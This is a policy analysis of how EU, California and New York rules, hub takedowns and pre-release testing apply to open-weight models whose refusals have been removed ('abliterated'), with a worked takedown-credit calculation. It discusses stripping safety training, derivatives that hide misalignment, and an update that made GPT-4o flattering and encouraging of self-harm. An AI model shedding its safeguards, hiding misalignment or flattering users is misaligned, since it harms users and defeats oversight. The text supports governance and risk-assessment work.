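Alternatively, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* to measure the change in behaviour directly, by comparing either the original and modified models' capability profiles or their answers to individual questions, with compute and data as proxies. The study was written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre but does not represent the Commission's position. The choice of method would matter a great deal for refusal removals, because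 an abliterated model might have nearly the same capability profile as its parent but give very different answers to harmful requests.

Removing a model's refusals arguably already makes some modifiers providers. The general test mentions systemic risk, and removing the refusals of a highly capable model could increase that risk significantly with almost no compute. However, the Commission's FAQ says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they exceed the one-third threshold. The argument has some support in the guidelines but is unlikely to guide enforcement soon. Even if it succeeded, hobbyists may be excluded because the Act covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity. Modifiers who did become providers would mainly have to document the modification itself, though those who modified a model with systemic risk would have heavier duties.

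### What the original provider still has to do

The original provider's duties depend mainly on the model's size. Providers who publish under a free and open-source licence are exempt from most documentation duties. They must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, but neither shows how a derivative behaves.

The exemption ends if the model has systemic risk, which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The provider of a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, test it adversarially, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and continue to assess risks after release. The Act defines systemic risk to include reasonably foreseeable harm that can spread through the supply chain, so a provider could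 hardly ignore the near certainty that somebody will remove the model's refusals.

The hypothetical eight-billion-parameter model was trained with about a fourteenth of the compute at which the presumption applies. Unless the Commission designates the model, neither its provider nor anyone who removes its refusals has a duty under these rules to test how it behaves after modification. The same is probably true for many derivatives, since people often modify small models.

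A company that builds a derivative into a product may have separate duties as the provider of an AI system. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* reports that amendments published in 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as employment and critical infrastructure, to 2 December 2027. (It also dates the guidelines on general-purpose models to July 2026, but the Commission's own page gives July 2025.) The same amendments ban systems designed to make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that providers market without reasonable measures to prevent such images. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Because the ban depends on what a system does, it applies even if the modifier used little compute.

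The EU rules can help an assessor find evidence, since providers of the largest models have to produce evaluations and incident reports. But an assessor can't use the rules to count how many models could fail separately. In the hypothetical release with 300 modifications, perhaps none would make the modifier a new provider, but each could still contain a flaw the others don't share.

### California and New York

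California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September, would have taken a different approach. It would have applied to "covered models" that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. It defined a "covered model derivative" as an unmodified copy, a copy changed after training by means other than fine-tuning, a copy combined with other software, or a copy fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Fine-tuning above that level, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model with a new responsible developer.

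For a model trained with exactly 10²⁶ operations, that limit is 30% of the original compute, close to the EU's one-third. Under the EU guidelines, a modification below the threshold usually creates no new provider, whereas SB 1047 would have left the original developer partly responsible for the derivative. The developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm, and to consider modifications after training in its tests. An abliterated copy would clearly have been a derivative. The duty to be able to shut models down covered only those the developer controlled, since a developer cannot shut down a copy that someone else controls.

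Newsom objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. His objection also applies to derivatives, because the bill would not have covered a modified copy of a model below the threshold, however badly the copy behaved.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has no equivalent category. It applies to "frontier developers", who have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. That total includes the developer's own later fine-tuning, but a third party who removes the model's refusals uses far fewer operations than the threshold. As Zhang notes, the law mainly requires developers to disclose how they govern and reduce risk. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier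 model. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, but this does little for derivatives whose failures they never hear about.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, is close to California's SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter and required developers to test whether somebody could modify a model in ways that increased the risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on the amendments. Many published summaries describe the June version, so an assessor should read the amended text.

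| Rule | Status in December 2026 | When a modifier takes on a developer's duties | Who must consider refusal removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and guidelines | Enforceable since August 2026; guidelines not binding | More than a third of the original training compute | Original provider, if the model has systemic risk |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | At least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and more than $10 million | Original developer of a covered model |
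| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations of their own | Nobody specifically |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Broadly as in SB 53 | Nobody specifically |

### Testing the worst derivative before release

Some developers consider derivatives before release even where no law requires it. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues made a more dangerous version. They trained it to stop refusing requests and to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with other open models and with o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. The modified version remained less capable than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its threshold for high risk, and this result contributed to the decision to publish. The modified version did somewhat better than existing open models on some biology tests.

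OpenAI's release decision therefore depended partly on the worst derivative it could build, rather than the model it intended people to use. In an exposure calculation, one such test can show whether any derivative is likely to pass the capability cut-off. If the worst version falls well below the cut-off, the assessor can reasonably set the capability term to zero for much of the lineage, at least for the harms tested. The result becomes less reliable as modifiers find better training methods and tools. Like other misuse tests, the test provides no evidence about misaligned goals.

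Tse and colleagues go further in the framework for Concordia AI and Z.AI, which adapts the risk thresholds for closed models to open ones. Developers of open-weight models should leave a wider safety margin, and they set its size by considering four dimensions together:

- *Deployment environment* covers where and under what oversight people will run the model. The developer of an open-weight model can neither choose nor observe this.
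- *Threat source* covers who or what could cause harm, from malicious users to accidents and the model's own misalignment. One skilled team can remove the safeguards and republish the result, so even people who could not have done this themselves gain access to it.
- *Enabling capability* is what a well-resourced modifier could get out of the weights, not what the model does as released.
- *Societal resilience* is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. Open models can improve it by giving defenders better tools.

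A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. A capability that would be acceptable behind a company's API can therefore be unacceptable in an open release, and that judgement can change if defences improve. The result places the model in a green, yellow or red zone, which correspond to full release, restricted or staged release, and suspension.

Tse and colleagues leave assessors to combine the four dimensions by judgement, without a formula, so an assessor cannot turn a zone into a probability. A zone also covers many possible derivatives. In an estimate, the framework is mainly useful as a checklist of assumptions, such as whether the assessor has considered what a professional team, as well as a hobbyist, could do with the weights. Tse and colleagues also warn that estimates of the remaining risk should have a wider range for open models,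 because a small amount of fine-tuning can undo safety training and common tests can overstate how durable safeguards are.

The two approaches differ most in what they require after release. The gpt-oss test informs a decision and requires nothing afterwards, whereas Tse and colleagues want developers to monitor derivatives on public hubs, look for patterns of abuse on comparable closed services, and share warnings and incident reports. They also discuss hidden marks in the weights that could help trace a derivative to its source, though a determined modifier can remove them. If a developer moves a published model into the red zone, only these measures are still available.

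### What hubs remove, and what stays online

A hub can remove a file from its own site, which the original developer cannot do. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, hosts a copy of the *Hugging Face Content Policy*. The policy restricts content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that attempts to generate malicious code. Hugging Face can remove such content and suspend accounts, and according to ConductAtlas, users can contest its decisions.

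These clauses depend mostly on a file's purpose. A model that its maker advertises for cyberattacks is easy to classify, but a general-purpose model without refusals could help a security tester, a novelist or a criminal. In November 2026, Stokel-Walker reported in *Transformer* that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many other models without safeguards remained. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, told him that abliterated models were "certainly problematic". It is unclear whether they break Hugging Face's policy, and the answer may change under Nvidia, which has bought the hub.

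Hugging Face forbids sexual content made without consent, but its enforcement has been incomplete. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found more than a dozen tools from one user for making such images of public figures. The hub had removed some similar tools after earlier press reports, but others stayed online, and most of the users identified in those reports still seemed to have accounts. These tools are small add-ons for image models, so they are little evidence of how often language models are misaligned. They do suggest that an assessor should not assume a hub has removed the models its policy prohibits.

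10a Labs concludes that taking down an original modification does not meaningfully reduce its availability, because other accounts have usually posted repackagings by then. The disappearance of the redistributor Triangle104 is a partial test of this conclusion. The account had posted 936 repackagings, or 11% of the total, and its profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs reports that copies persist elsewhere but does not measure how much use fell.

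People can also save copies of models before a ban takes effect. After pressure from payment processors, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced that it would remove models of real people. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, Civitai users organised an archiving campaign on the chat service Discord and uploaded the models to Hugging Face. Civitai had given uploaders some notice. A sudden removal might have worked better, though it would still have missed the copies that people had already downloaded.

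### How much credit a planned takedown deserves

Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference between open and closed models with two OpenAI releases. When an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering and led it to encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored an earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but users would have to choose to install it.

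A risk estimate should therefore give planned takedowns little credit. The reduction in exposure is roughly the product of five factors:

reduction = chance of a takedown × share of the period remaining × share of later use that comes from new installations × share of those installations that the removed pages would have supplied × share of those users who do not find another copy.

Suppose a hub is certain to remove the page of a misaligned modification three months into a one-year forecast, and that use is spread evenly over the year. New installations would account for 60% of the remaining use. The page would have supplied 30% of them, and half of the people looking for it find another copy. The reduction is

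1 × 0.75 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 6.8%.

If the hub also removed every repackaging, the fourth factor would rise to 1 and the reduction to 22.5%. If the chance of any takedown were only one in five, the two figures would fall to 1.4% and 4.5%. All these inputs are invented, but the calculation shows why a policy that sounds decisive may have a small effect.

A takedown does even less to reduce the chance that at least one misaligned system runs, because removing a model's page cannot undo a run that has already started. Hubs also act mainly on problems that someone has noticed, and nobody has a reason to report a derivative that hides its misalignment. An assessor should give the most credit to checks that happen before publication, and some to hosted services, whose operators can stop every customer's access at once.

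### Where the duty should fall

SB 1047's supporters wanted to put the main duty on developers, and there is a good technical argument for that. Only the original developer can decide what the model learns in its original training. Tse and colleagues describe filtering dangerous material out of the training data as one of the most durable defences, because modifiers cannot easily restore knowledge the model never had. But Casper and colleagues find that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for tendencies such as toxicity or refusal. A duty to filter could therefore limit what a misaligned derivative can do without making misalignment less likely.

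Opponents also worry that such duties would harm open models. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, an opinion piece from DeepLearning.AI, argues that openness exposes problems and makes technology safer, and accuses closed developers of lobbying to hamper their competitors. This is a strong objection to licensing every release, but a weaker one to requiring tests of the worst likely derivative, since OpenAI did such testing and still released its model.

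Putting the duty on modifiers holds people responsible for changes they chose to make. They know what data they used and can compare the modified model with its parent. The strongest objection is that models with refusals removed come from many producers, most of them occasional, and a regulator would struggle to find many of them. Careful fine-tuners would do most of the paperwork while anonymous ones ignored it. A behavioural threshold of the kind Pacchiardi and colleagues study would at least exempt harmless modifications, if somebody paid for the tests.

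Supporters of enforcement by hubs point out that it would involve far fewer parties. A few accounts do much of the repackaging, and Tse and colleagues count identity checks and monitoring by platforms among the main options left after a model's release. But as the Civitai case shows, users move files to whichever site accepts them. Hubs also see who downloads a model but not how it is used, so they cannot tell a security researcher from a thief. They could still require uploaders to name each model's parent and training data, which would help assessors even if it did not prevent misuse.

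Hosting services can see more of how a model is used because it runs on their machines. SC Media reports that Abliteration.ai offers a moderation layer that lets customers set their own limits, and that its co-founder wants defenders to be able to imitate attackers and "move as fast as possible". A duty to verify customers would fit that purpose, since legitimate security teams can usually identify themselves. However, Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* describes an audit by the non-profit AI Forensics of Spaces, the apps that users run on Hugging Face's cloud. Only 3% of the Spaces audited had any moderation of their outputs.

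A duty on hosts would cover much of the exposure that matters most, because the largest open models need servers that few individuals can afford. Customers turned away by a host could still download small models and run them themselves, so the duty would cover less once models that run on home computers catch up with the largest ones.
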